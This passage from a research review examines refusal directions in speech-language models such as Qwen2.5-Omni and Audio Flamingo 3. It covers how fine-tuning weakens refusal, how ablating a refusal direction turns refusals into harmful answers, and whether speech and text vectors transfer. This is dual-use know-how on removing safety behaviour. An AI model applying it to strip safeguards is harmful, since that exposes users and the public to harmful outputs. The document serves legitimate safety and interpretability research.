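They also measured what happened to refusal inside the models. Before any fine-tuning, they ran each model on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, read aloud by a speech synthesiser. At the last prompt position in every layer $l$, they subtracted the average activation for answered requests from the average for refused ones, as Lin and colleagues did for their compliance-to-refusal vector, and scaled the result to unit length. They then held this direction, $\hat{r}^{(l)}$, fixed and computed the average projection of the 520 requests onto it in each fine-tuned model $\theta$:

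$$\bar{p}_\theta^{(l)} = \frac{1}{520}\sum_{x} h_{\theta}^{(l)}(x) \cdot \hat{r}^{(l)}$$

In both original models, the projection rises steeply between layers 20 and 26. The table gives the results for the smallest of three training sets.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Attack success on speech | Projection at layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Nothing | 7.7% | 186 |
| | Speech | 20.2% | 34 |
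| | Transcripts | 2.1% | Close to 186 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Nothing | 0.2% | 310 |
| | Speech | 9.4% | 37 |
| | Transcripts | 16.4% | 42 |

In Audio Flamingo 3, training on speech was the only kind of training that weakened the refusal signal. With the largest training set, the projection fell to 8 and attack success reached 32.1%. In Qwen2.5-Omni, both kinds of training weakened the signal.

Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to the projectors. They say Audio Flamingo 3's projector, a small two-layer network, compresses speech into a narrow region far from the text on which the backbone learned to refuse. Training on speech changes how the backbone behaves in that region, while training on text does not. Qwen2.5-Omni, they say, passes Whisper's outputs to the backbone unmodified, so speech and text overlap and either kind of training can damage the same refusal boundary.

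### Problems with the projector explanation

The description of Qwen2.5-Omni conflicts with the Qwen team's technical report. The team trained both the encoder and an audio adapter, so the encoder's outputs are no longer Whisper's and don't reach the backbone unmodified. Even Whisper-large-v3's original outputs would have to be converted, because they are vectors of 1,280 numbers and the backbone's activations have several thousand. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) also describe the model as having a projector, which they froze when they trained Qwen2.5-Omni further in *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models*.

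Roh and colleagues' t-SNE plots show the outputs of three separate encoders, not those of either model's projector. Audio Flamingo 3's projector might still place speech further from text than Qwen2.5-Omni's does, but the plots don't show this.

The result for transcripts also fits poorly with their explanation. If a gap between speech and text protected spoken refusals from text training, the number of successful attacks on Audio Flamingo 3 should have stayed about the same, but it fell from 40 out of 520 requests to 11. Text training changed how this model handled harmful speech, but in the opposite direction from Qwen2.5-Omni. Different training settings may partly explain this, since the learning rate was five times as high for Qwen2.5-Omni.

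The projections are hard to interpret too. After training on speech, Qwen2.5-Omni's projection fell by 88%, yet the automatic judge still classed more than 90% of its answers as harmless. If the model had only stopped refusing one request in ten, the average projection should have fallen by much less. Perhaps many of the harmless answers were no longer refusals, or perhaps training on short factual answers moved the activations for every kind of prompt. Measuring the projection of harmless requests before and after training would help distinguish these explanations.

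The size of the drop also doesn't consistently match the loss of safety. Roh and colleagues describe the suppression in Qwen2.5-Omni as deeper after text training than after speech training. But with the smallest training set, both the projection and attack success were higher after text training, the projection only slightly (42 versus 37).

The direction for Qwen2.5-Omni is unreliable because the original model answered only one of the 520 requests. The "answered" average is therefore the activation for a single prompt and reflects that prompt's particular topic and wording. Audio Flamingo 3 answered 40, which reduces this kind of error by a factor of about six. Roh and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and reply that the directions still clearly separate the fine-tuned models, but any direction along which fine-tuning moves the activations would also separate them.

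The study also never computes a refusal direction from written requests, so it cannot show whether speech and text have different refusal directions in either of the two models. It does show that training in one modality can affect spoken refusals differently in the two models.

### Recognising harm without refusing it

Roh and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests but no longer refuse them, which they call a "recognition-refusal dissociation". Their main argument is that the audio encoder was frozen, so the backbone received the same information about each recording before and after training.

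This shows that the information was still available, but not that the backbone still used it to recognise harm. An encoder can represent the words of a request without representing that the request is harmful. The backbone has to recognise the harm, and fine-tuning did change the backbone. The argument would also apply to text models, where LoRA usually leaves the token embeddings unchanged. A direct test would be to train a classifier on activations from the backbone's middle layers to separate harmful from harmless speech, then check whether it still works after fine-tuning.

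An experiment with a system prompt provides better evidence. Roh and colleagues took a badly damaged version of each model and added a written system prompt to refuse harmful requests. Attack success on AdvBench fell from 24.4% to zero in Audio Flamingo 3 and from 30.1% to 0.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni. The models could evidently still refuse, and they probably still recognised harm, since the instruction covered only harmful requests. But the prompt might also have made them refuse harmless speech, which the experiment did not test.

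### What plots from 2024 showed

The idea that models differ in how they organise speech is older than these experiments. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) made t-SNE plots of 350 harmful questions and 350 harmless counterparts, using each model's last-layer activations at the last position. They also measured how often the models gave harmful answers in five attempts per question.

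| Model | Harmful answers, written questions | Harmful answers, spoken questions | Harmful and harmless speech in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 19.5% | 56.7% | Mixed together |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.9% | 28.1% | Separated by a narrow boundary |
| SALMONN-7B | 50.5% | 52.1% | Mixed together |
| SALMONN-13B | 62.6% | 68.8% | Mixed together |

In Qwen-Audio, harmful and harmless questions formed distinct groups when written but not when spoken. In Qwen2-Audio, spoken and written questions shared one cluster, and the boundary between harmful and harmless questions was clear for text but narrower for speech. The SALMONN models did not separate harmful from harmless questions in either form. Their Vicuna backbones had no safety training, so these results are better evidence about the backbones than about how audio was attached to them.

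The plot of Qwen2-Audio seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, who used t-SNE on the same model to argue that speech is organised differently. Neither plot resolves the disagreement, because t-SNE doesn't preserve directions. The change between the two Qwen models is more informative, because Yang and colleagues compare both with the same text model, Qwen-7B-Chat. This change at least shows that two speech-language models from one family can treat harmful speech very differently.

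### What newer models show

Newer models refuse plain harmful speech about equally well despite having different front ends. For *CONVEXLLM*, Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested their own model and ten others on the 520 spoken AdvBench requests. Nine of the eleven models refused at least 93%, including Audio Flamingo 3 (99.4%); Kimi-Audio, which combines two audio encoders (100%); and MiMo-Audio, which converts sound into audio tokens (98.1%). The other two, WavLLM and SALMONN-13B, refused 58.7% and 3.5%.

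These scores should vary more if the design of the front end determined whether safety training carries over to speech. But the benchmark is too easy to show smaller differences. Qwen2-Audio refused 99.2% of these requests, although more than a quarter of its answers were harmful in the 2024 tests, which used different questions and added a written instruction to give detailed steps.

The direct comparisons of refusal vectors also come from newer models, and they suggest that speech and text share a refusal direction. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* reports a cosine similarity of 0.974 between the speech and text vectors in Qwen2.5-Omni, and Guo and colleagues found high similarity across formats in three omni-modal models. No comparable figure exists for Qwen-Audio or SALMONN, so it is unclear whether the vectors are more alike in newer models or the older models also had a shared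 direction.

### Similar middle layers and different answers

Research on ordinary questions shows in more detail where speech and text representations become similar. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same questions as speech and as text. They matched each text token with the corresponding stretch of audio and compared the activations using CKA, a similarity measure that is 1 when two sets of activations have the same internal arrangement and near 0 when their arrangements are unrelated.

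In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o 2.6, the representations of speech and text became similar in a broad band of middle layers, roughly layers 10 to 21 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni. On one benchmark, each speech layer in this band was almost equally similar to about six text layers. Qwen2-Audio had no such band. In LLaMA-Omni, the similarity was broad and less specific to particular layers.

This fits the third view, since Qwen2-Audio is also the model in which Lin and colleagues' speech vectors failed. However, CKA can't show whether a refusal direction is shared, because it ignores rotation. Suppose three written prompts have activations $(0, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, and their spoken versions have $(0, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-2, 0)$. The second set is the first after a quarter turn, so CKA is exactly 1. But if the first prompt is harmless and the second harmful, the step from the first to the second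 is $(1, 0)$ for text and $(0, 1)$ for speech, and the cosine between these steps is 0. CKA also mostly reflects the directions with the most variance, so two sets of activations could have a low CKA and still share one direction that matters for refusal.

The main analysis also compares positions within a question, whereas refusal vectors are computed by comparing one position across many prompts. Hsu and colleagues ran a second analysis closer to the refusal-vector method, using the last position of each of 100 questions to check whether correct pairs of spoken and written questions aligned better than mismatched pairs. Of the four combinations of model and benchmark, only Qwen2.5-Omni on SpeechMMLU, a spoken test of general knowledge, passed all their criteria.

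Even where the middle layers align, the models don't always reach the same answer from speech as from text. Hsu and colleagues tracked the margin in Qwen2.5-Omni, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer, on 1,000 reasoning questions. In layers 23 to 28, the text margin was larger by 0.14 on average for the 233 questions that the model answered correctly only from text, and the speech margin was larger by 0.23 for the 107 that it answered correctly only from speech. Some difference is expected because they grouped the questions by outcome, but the result shows in which layers the two inputs diverge.

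Roh and colleagues found that the refusal projection rises in nearly the same layers. A spoken request could therefore resemble its written version through the middle of the network and still lead to a different decision about whether to refuse. This is only an inference, because the margins come from reasoning questions, not harmful requests.

### Does the interface matter, or the training?

Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni differ in their front ends, but also in their backbones, audio data and training methods. Hsu and colleagues say that their results don't identify a cause, and that finding one would require models trained on matched data. Other experiments come closer to identifying a cause by changing one part at a time.

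In *CONVEXLLM*, Hsu, Liu and colleagues connected the same Whisper encoder to the same Qwen3.5-2B backbone through three different interfaces: a two-layer network (MLP), a Q-Former, and a new interface called C-GATE. At each audio position, C-GATE outputs a weighted average of 16 of the backbone's own token embeddings, so its output always stays within the region those embeddings span. The three interfaces had almost exactly the same number of parameters, and the final stage of training used the same data and settings for each.

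To measure alignment, they averaged the activations over each spoken or written question, subtracted what all the questions had in common, and computed the cosine between the spoken and written versions. They did this for 200 questions, using a separate set of models trained on a shorter schedule. The last column gives the difference between the fully trained models' average scores on written and spoken tasks.

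| Interface | Length of speech inputs (text: 0.65) | Cosine after block 7 of 24 | Gap between written and spoken scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-GATE | About the same as text | 0.69 | 2.9 points |
| MLP | 36.7 | 0.45 | 3.9 points |
| Q-Former | 25.2 | 0.44 | 7.4 points |

The MLP and the Q-Former also placed speech in a small cluster, while C-GATE spread it over the region occupied by text. This result supports Roh and colleagues' idea that a projector can keep speech separate from text, even though they misdescribed Qwen2.5-Omni. It is also the best evidence that the interface matters, since little else differed. But the MLP caught up with C-GATE by the last block, with a cosine of 0.67, so a difference at the input need not persist into the late layers, where the refusal signal is strongest. The comparison has only one training run per interface and doesn't measure refusal directions.

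Training can change how often a model refuses spoken requests just as much, even when the design stays fixed. In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attached the same kind of front end to four text models and trained each on about 637,000 spoken dialogues. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained with LoRA, refused 32% of spoken AdvBench requests after 2,000 steps and 84% after 10,000. It refused 88% of the written versions at both points. When they trained all the weights instead, it refused 98% of the spoken requests after 10,000 steps.

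At first, the model may not have understood much speech. After 2,000 steps with LoRA, it answered 26% of spoken multiple-choice science questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing among four options. By 6,000 steps it refused 80% of harmful speech but still answered only 36% of the science questions correctly, so refusal carried over to speech sooner than this kind of reasoning. Xiang and colleagues had filtered the dialogues for safety, which suggests the model mostly inherited these refusals from the backbone.

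They also found that checkpoints with better alignment tended to have a smaller performance gap. For each checkpoint, they averaged the cosine between speech and text activations over all layers and compared it with the difference in benchmark scores. A linear fit explained 75% of the variation in the gap with LoRA ($R^2 = 0.75$), but only 39% with full fine-tuning. Many of these checkpoints come from successive stages of the same runs. Training tends to improve both alignment and spoken accuracy, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

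Aligning speech vectors more closely with text can improve accuracy, but evidently not in every model. For each question, Xiang and colleagues turned the three worst-aligned speech vectors to point the same way as their text counterparts. On a set of spoken factual questions, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 49.2% in Llama-3.1-8B trained with LoRA, but fell from 36.5% to 32.9% in the fully fine-tuned version.

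Wang, Lu and colleagues narrowed the gap between written and spoken accuracy while keeping Qwen2.5-Omni's encoder and projector frozen. They trained the backbone with reinforcement learning, partly rewarding it for producing similar activations when it reasoned from speech and from text. The average gap on two benchmarks shrank from 4.9 to 1.7 points. The projector alone therefore doesn't determine how well a model can use speech, because the backbone can adapt to what it receives.

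### A comparison that would separate the causes

The third view is plausible for the general alignment of speech and text, since both the interface and the training affect it. For refusal directions, the evidence is mainly a comparison of Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, which also differ in their audio data and in how often they refused before fine-tuning. There are at least three possible causes, and a comparison of two models can't show which of them matters.

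A better experiment would start from a single text model that reliably refuses harmful requests. Researchers would attach two different projectors and train each version on the same audio, once with the text model frozen and once with it trainable. They would repeat each combination with several random seeds. In every model, they would compute one refusal vector from spoken requests and one from written requests, using the same requests throughout. They would then measure the cosine similarity between the two vectors at each layer and test each vector on the other kind of input.

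If the projector determines whether the direction is shared, results should differ between projectors under the same training. If adapting the backbone matters more, results should differ between frozen and trainable backbones with the same projector. Further runs could vary the audio data. The models would also need similar spoken refusal rates and similar accuracy in understanding speech, because a model that misrecognizes requests could appear to have a different refusal direction. Contrasting harmful with harmless requests would avoid estimating a vector from only one or two answered prompts.

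Existing models allow an easier first test. Ultravox 0.4 and DeSTA2.5-Audio both use a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as their backbone, so with the same prompt format they have the same refusal vector for text. Any difference between their speech vectors must come from what their front ends feed into the backbone. Researchers would have to withhold the transcript that DeSTA2.5-Audio normally supplies, which could make the model less reliable. The front ends were also trained on different data, so the test could show that the front end matters but not whether its design or its training is responsible.

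## Whether a vector from one modality works in the other

Researchers can test all three views by fitting a refusal direction on written requests, removing it while the model processes spoken ones, and measuring how much refusal drops. If speech and text share the direction, the drop should be about as large as for a direction fitted on speech. If speech has its own organisation, the drop should be close to zero. If sharing depends on the architecture, the drop should vary between models. Foo and Lee ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-Omni as part of a wider search for the layers where refusal of speech depends on a single direction.

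### The prompts and the intervention

Foo and Lee collected 588 harmful requests in 14 categories of harm: 498 from AdvBench, 79 from HarmBench and 11 from JailbreakBench, another text benchmark. Each request is paired with a harmless prompt on the same subject. For example, a request to write malware is paired with a question about how incident responders contain malware. A speech synthesiser converted all 1,176 prompts to speech in one voice.

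Each direction is the difference in means between harmful and harmless clips, and it was tested only on categories left out of the fit. The main test withholds four categories with 238 pairs. A second version withholds one category at a time and pools the results over 584 pairs.

The intervention removes the direction at one layer, at every token position, and rescales each activation to its original length. Arditi and colleagues removed their direction at every layer. Intervening on one layer at a time shows at which layers refusal depends on the direction, but later layers may compensate for the removal.

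The outcome is the change in the refusal margin on harmful clips, $\Delta G = G_{\text{ablated}} - G_{\text{original}}$. Because the step from logits to probabilities divides every term by the same number, the margin is also a log ratio of probabilities:

$$G(x) = \log \frac{P(\text{first token in } R)}{P(\text{first token in } C)}$$

Qwen2.5-Omni's average margin on the withheld harmful clips was 6.85, so refusal openers were typically about $e^{6.85} \approx 940$ times as likely as compliance openers. A change of −7.10 divides that ratio by about 1,200 and makes the two roughly equally likely.

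Foo and Lee fixed the lists of openers, eight for refusal and seven for compliance, before running any intervention. The refusal list includes "I" by itself, which could begin many other answers. But in the answers they saved from this model, all 300 refusals began with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I".

### Where removing the direction matters

| Removed from Qwen2.5-Omni | Change in margin, four categories withheld | Change in margin, one category withheld at a time |
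|---|---|---|
| Projector, one direction | −0.013 | −0.005 |
| Projector, 16-dimensional subspace | −0.14 | Not tested |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 | −3.29 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 | −7.53 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 | Not tested |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 | −4.96 |

Random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02 at any site in the main comparison. The effect of the fitted direction peaks at layer 17 and is still about half that size at layer 26 of 28. Foo and Lee use layer 16 to represent this band.

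The near-zero result at the projector is less informative than the contrast makes it seem. Each projector output covers about 40 milliseconds of sound, but the harm in a request depends on how its words combine, so it would be surprising if one direction there represented "harmful request". Foo and Lee also fitted the direction to outputs averaged over each clip, which discards the order of the sounds. Removing a direction from the token embeddings of a written request might well have just as little effect. The result is therefore consistent with all three views, and the front end could still determine whether a spoken request activates the backbone's refusal direction.

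The model was using the audio, since the margin fell by 4.7 when Foo and Lee set the encoder's output to zero on 16 clips. If those clips started near the average of 6.85, a margin of about 2 remained without any audio. This may be because "I" counts as a refusal opener, and a model that receives no speech may start with "I didn't catch that". The drop is therefore not a good estimate of how much refusal depends on the audio. Foo and Lee also removed a direction inside the encoder and saw no change, but they dismiss this test because only 2–3% of the removed component would have survived the encoder's final processing.

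Adding the layer-16 direction to harmless clips had the opposite effect to removing it. When the added vector was scaled to the average distance between harmful and harmless prompts, the margin rose by 7.24. Adding random directions lowered the margin by 0.24.

In another test, Foo and Lee tried to restore refusal with a single number per clip. They recorded the component along the direction at the last position of the prompt, removed the direction everywhere, then added the recorded component back at every position. They measured the recovery as

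$$\frac{G_{\text{restored}} - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Average recovery was 0.95. Ablation had lowered the mean margin from 6.85 to −0.25, so this corresponds to a restored margin of about 6.5. Restoring a random coordinate recovered nothing. High recovery is partly built into the test, because at the last position the restoration almost exactly undoes the ablation. But all the other positions received the same number regardless of their original component, and only 5% of the effect was lost. The margin therefore seems to depend little on how the component along the direction varies between positions.

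### Computing a transfer ratio

For the cross-modal test, Foo and Lee fed the same prompts to the backbone as text and fitted a second direction at the same position. Write $\Delta G_{\text{audio}}(r)$ for the change in margin when direction $r$ is removed while the model processes speech. The two transfer ratios are

$$T_{\text{text}\to\text{audio}} = \frac{\Delta G_{\text{audio}}(r_{\text{text}})}{\Delta G_{\text{audio}}(r_{\text{audio}})}, \qquad T_{\text{audio}\to\text{text}} = \frac{\Delta G_{\text{text}}(r_{\text{audio}})}{\Delta G_{\text{text}}(r_{\text{text}})}$$

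Each ratio compares the effects of directions from the two modalities on the same inputs. At layer 16, the text-to-speech ratio is 0.99, so if removing the speech direction changes the margin by −7.10, removing the text direction changes it by about −7.03.

The ratio from speech to text is 0.73, meaning that the speech direction changed the margin on written requests 73% as much as the text direction did. Foo and Lee publish only the ratios, so the size of either change is unknown. If the text direction changed the margin by −7, for example, the speech direction changed it by about −5.1.

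A ratio near 1 could also arise if both directions pushed the margin down to a floor. This is unlikely here, because ablation at layer 17 lowers the margin by about two units more than at layer 16.

Removing either direction has the same effect on speech, even though the cosine between them is 0.76, an angle of about 41 degrees. A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose refusal depends only on the horizontal coordinate, the text direction is $(1, 0)$ and the speech direction is $(0.76, 0.65)$. The vertical part of the speech direction then reflects something about harmful speech that doesn't affect refusal.

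A harmful spoken request has the activation $(7.6, 6.5)$. Without the rescaling step, removing the speech direction gives $(0, 0)$ and removing the text direction gives $(0, 6.5)$. The horizontal coordinate falls to zero in both cases, so the transfer ratio is 1. A written request has the activation $(10, 0)$. Removing the text direction lowers its horizontal coordinate to zero, but removing the speech direction leaves $(4.2, -4.9)$. The horizontal coordinate falls by 5.8 instead of 10, so the transfer ratio is 0.58.

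The measured ratios have the same asymmetry, though the match isn't exact. This suggests that text gives a cleaner estimate of the direction the model uses for refusal, and that speech adds an irrelevant part. If each direction had its own irrelevant part of equal size, both ratios would be 0.76, which is close to the measured 0.73 but far from 0.99. Both directions may have an irrelevant part, with a larger one in speech. The layers after the intervention also aren't linear, so the calculated ratios are only approximate.

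This is the strongest evidence that speech and text share a refusal direction in Qwen2.5-Omni. But it comes from one layer of one model, and other studies had already found speech and text unusually close in that model. Measuring the same ratios in Qwen2-Audio, where Lin and colleagues' speech vectors failed, would help much more to settle the disagreement.

Because every clip is a verbatim reading of a written prompt, the direction might depend on particular wording. To test this, Foo and Lee used a language model to paraphrase the prompts. They kept 47 paraphrases that preserved the intent and shared less than 30% of their combined vocabulary with the original. A direction fitted on the other 541 pairs had 0.75 times as large an effect on paraphrased speech as on verbatim speech (95% interval 0.65 to 0.84). Wording therefore accounts for at most part of the effect. The test changes the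 wording only within speech, so it doesn't show how well a direction fitted on text would work on paraphrased speech.

### Why the same model gives cosines of 0.76 and 0.974

Wang and colleagues found a cosine of 0.974 in the same model, also by comparing differences in means between harmful and harmless prompts, so the gap needs an explanation.

The choice of harmless prompts is the most likely explanation for the difference between the two studies. Wang and colleagues contrasted AdvBench with 500 separately collected harmless requests, so their vectors probably capture differences in subject as well as in harmfulness. A clear recording conveys the subject as well as text does, which makes the speech and text vectors more alike. Foo and Lee matched each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject, which removed much of this shared subject information from their vectors.

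How large would the common part have to be? Suppose each vector consists of a shared part of length $s$ and a part of length $m$ specific to its modality, all perpendicular to each other. Then

$$\cos\theta = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + m^2}$$

A cosine of 0.76 requires $s/m = 1.8$, and one of 0.974 requires $s/m = 6.1$. The ratio of the shared part's length to the specific part's would therefore have to be about 3.4 times as large in Wang and colleagues' vectors. Differences in subject could plausibly explain this. If so, the higher cosine doesn't mean that refusal is represented more similarly in speech and text.

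The template wording of Foo and Lee's harmless prompts should instead raise the cosine between the speech and text vectors, because it creates a difference in style that is present in both modalities. Foo and Lee's figure is also for layer 16, and vectors from later layers may be more alike because they increasingly reflect the first word of the answer. Computing the cosine at every layer for both sets of prompts would separate these explanations.

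For predicting whether a text vector will work on speech, the transfer ratio is more useful than either cosine.

### Adding a vector from text

Researchers have tested transfer by addition in more models than transfer by ablation. When Wang and colleagues added a text vector in Qwen2.5-Omni, the model refused more harmful requests split between text and audio, but at higher strengths it also refused many harmless ones. D'Incà and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for images. As they steered vision-language models more strongly with a text vector, the models generally refused more unsafe inputs but also more safe ones. Gemma 3 refused few safe inputs, but it became less safe at high strengths.

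Vectors from text can also improve spoken reasoning. In *Nudging Hidden States*, Ieong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models maths problems with and without a short cue to reason step by step, and averaged the difference in activations over 100 problems. They computed one vector from written problems and another from synthesised speech. They then added each vector while the models answered spoken questions that already included a prompt to reason step by step.

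| Model | Accuracy without steering | With vector from speech | With vector from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 50.7% | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 57.9% | 58.9% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 77.7% | 78.7% | 78.5% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 31.5% | 31.9% | 35.9% |

The text vector improved accuracy in all four models, by 2.5 points on average, compared with 1.4 for the speech vector. It also needed less data. In Voxtral, the text vector nearly reached its best accuracy with ten problems, while the speech vector kept improving up to about 40. Both results fit the idea that text gives a cleaner estimate of a shared direction.

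However, the gains are small, and Ieong and colleagues didn't compare them with random vectors. Both vectors also come from the difference made by the same cue, so they may mostly capture the model's response to that cue, regardless of how it received the problem. The same caveat applies to SARSteer's vector, which comes from a written refusal.

### Readable at layer 8 but hardly used there

To test how well each layer distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts, Foo and Lee measured every prompt's component along the direction and computed the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt has a larger component than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUROC was at least 0.997 at every backbone layer where they intervened, including layer 8. But removing the direction at layer 8 changed the margin by only −0.103, about a seventieth of the effect at layer 16.

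The AUROC is near-perfect partly because the test was easy. The 177 evaluation pairs came from the same categories as the fitting data, and many of the harmless prompts may have been identifiable from their template wording alone. This strengthens the warning about probes, because a classifier can be almost perfect for reasons unrelated to refusal.

Another possibility is that the information at layer 8 matters, but later layers rebuild it after the ablation. Foo and Lee removed the directions at layers 8 to 15 together and got a change of −6.01, or 85% of the layer-16 effect in the same run. This would be expected if the layers can replace each other. But layer 15 has a large effect on its own, so the joint test can't distinguish this explanation from the simpler one that only the later layers matter. Removing the directions at layers 8 to 13 would be a cleaner test.

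The ablation peak at layer 17 shows only that the margin depends on this component passing through that layer. It doesn't show that the model decides to refuse there, because earlier layers may have already detected the harm and later ones may turn the signal into words.

Researchers often cite classifiers and similarity scores as evidence for shared representations, but neither shows that the model uses those representations. A classifier trained on written requests might label spoken ones perfectly at layer 8, where the direction hardly affects refusal. Hsu and colleagues found a similar problem with reasoning questions. When they made speech activations statistically more like text, by matching their means and standard deviations at the input layer, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 46.8%.

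### From the first token to the full answer

Foo and Lee repeated the ablation on four other speech-language models. The table shows the results at one backbone layer for each model.

| Model | Harmful requests refused before ablation | Margin before ablation | Change in margin (layer) | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 (16) | 75% |
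| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | −4.22 (20) | 24% |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 (18) | 49% |
| Ultravox 0.4.1 | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 (20) | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 (20) | 0% |

The backbone mattered much more than the tested interface in every model. Removing the interface direction lowered the margin by 0.004 in Voxtral and 0.07 in DeSTA2.5. In Ultravox, it raised the margin by 0.40, a small shift towards refusal.

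The results for Audio Flamingo 3 and Voxtral are weaker than the others because neither model met the condition Foo and Lee had set in advance, which was to refuse at least 70% of harmful requests and answer at least 80% of harmless ones. Foo and Lee also fitted and tested Audio Flamingo 3's direction on the same 41 prompts, so its change in margin isn't comparable with those of the other models. They excluded a sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, because it refused almost nothing.

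The change in margin predicts behaviour poorly. It is similar in DeSTA2.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni, but ablation turned three quarters of Qwen's refusals into harmful answers and none of DeSTA2.5's. The models' original margins explain part of this difference. Adding the change to the original margin gives about −0.3 for Qwen, −1.5 for Voxtral, 2.2 for DeSTA2.5 and 5.4 for Ultravox. These sums are rough because the two figures come from separate runs. They suggest that Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 still leaned towards refusal after ablation, but they don't explain why Ultravox gave more harmful answers than DeSTA2.5.

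Even the sign of the margin doesn't always match the full answer. Foo and Lee compared the sign with automatic judgements of 180 full answers from Qwen2.5-Omni. The two matched for 81% of all answers and for 97% of those with a margin above 3 or below −3. They matched for only 70% of the ablated answers, whose margins were close to zero. Different judges labelled the ablated and unablated answers, which could explain some of the gap.

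The 0.99 in the transfer result is a ratio of margins, so it doesn't show that removing the text direction would produce as many harmful answers to spoken requests as removing the speech direction does.

### How the harmless prompts affect the result

Foo and Lee tested how much the template wording of their harmless prompts matters by refitting the layer-16 direction with naturally worded harmless prompts from XSTest, a dataset designed to reveal unnecessary refusals. The effect on the margin shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. This was still far larger than the refitted direction's effect at layer 8 (−0.03), but its magnitude fell below the threshold of 3.55 that they used to identify layers in the causal band.

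The smaller figure may underestimate the role of refusal. XSTest prompts are meant to look dangerous, so they may partly activate the refusal direction. Subtracting their average would then remove some of the signal the direction is meant to capture. Results with two other synthetic voices support this explanation. Ablation lowered the margin on harmless XSTest prompts by 2.86 and 2.93, compared with 6.75 and 7.58 on the unsafe ones.

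As a further control, Foo and Lee fitted eight directions to differences between two groups of harmless prompts, which should be unrelated to harm. These directions changed the margin by 0.47 on average, but one changed it by 1.89, slightly more than the XSTest direction did. The original effect of 7.10 is well above all eight, but the refitted effect is not, so it is uncertain how much of the refitted direction is specific to refusal.

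The transfer ratios come from the original prompts, so some of the transfer could reflect the difference between commands and templates, which is the same in speech and text. Repeating the cross-modal test with XSTest prompts would show whether the ratios stay near 1.

Foo and Lee also tested only synthetic speech. The contrast between layer 16 and the projector also appeared with three other synthetic voices, but accents, hesitation and background noise in human recordings could change how closely speech activations resemble text activations.

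### Directions from other text models

In this experiment, a "text-fitted" direction comes from written prompts processed by Qwen2.5-Omni's backbone after its training on audio. The 0.99 is therefore a comparison of speech and text inside one model. It doesn't show whether the original text-only model had the same refusal direction, which developers would need to know before reusing an existing text vector.

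The two questions are the same for a model with a frozen backbone, such as DeSTA2.5-Audio, because written prompts pass through the original weights. But Foo and Lee measured transfer only in Qwen2.5-Omni, whose developers changed the backbone.

Han, Choi and Takahashi (2026), in *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?*, come closest to testing whether directions survive such changes. They took refusal directions from one model and ablated them in related models of the same width. They compared the resulting rise in attack success with the rise from the recipient's own direction:

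$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{donor}} - A_0}{A_{\text{own}} - A_0}$$

Here $A_0$ is the attack success rate before the intervention. In Qwen2.5-Omni, attack success on AdvBench rose from 4% to 66% with the model's own direction and to 81% with one from a related model, so $\eta$ is about 1.2. They also report successful transfer to Qwen2-Audio from the Qwen1.5 family of text models, although Qwen2-Audio's actual backbone was the earlier Qwen-7B.

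These results provide little evidence about speech. The prompts for Qwen2.5-Omni were written. Han and colleagues gave Qwen2-Audio spoken requests, but they also supplied the harmful request in writing, and the ablation still worked when the audio was silent. They conclude that the effect depends on the written text. A more informative test would give Qwen2-Audio only the spoken request and a neutral instruction.

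Their audio result does agree with Foo and Lee about the interface. Ablating a text direction in Qwen2-Audio's backbone raised attack success from 3% to 84%, while ablating a direction from audio at the projector raised it only from 2% to 3%. The effect sizes aren't directly comparable between the studies, because Han and colleagues usually subtract more than the whole component, which reverses it instead of removing it.

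They also measured how closely the directions from one model matched those in several others. None of these was a speech-language model, but the comparison shows that similarity can be a weak predictor of transfer.

| Recipient of the direction from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Highest cosine with the recipient's own directions | Transfer ($\eta$) |
|---|---|---|
| UltraMedical (medical model) | 0.82 | 0.84 |
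| LLaVA-Mini (vision-language model) | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Tulu-3 (general chat model) | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| CodeLlama (programming model) | 0.03 | 0.00 |

LLaVA-Mini is the closest parallel to a speech-language model, since it adds images to a text backbone, and the direction from text transferred to it completely. Relying on cosine similarity to predict transfer can be misleading, because Tulu-3 had a much higher cosine than Llama Guard 3 but much less transfer. That comparison is imperfect, though, because Llama Guard 3 labels requests instead of answering them, and Han and colleagues recomputed the donor direction with Llama Guard 3's prompt template.

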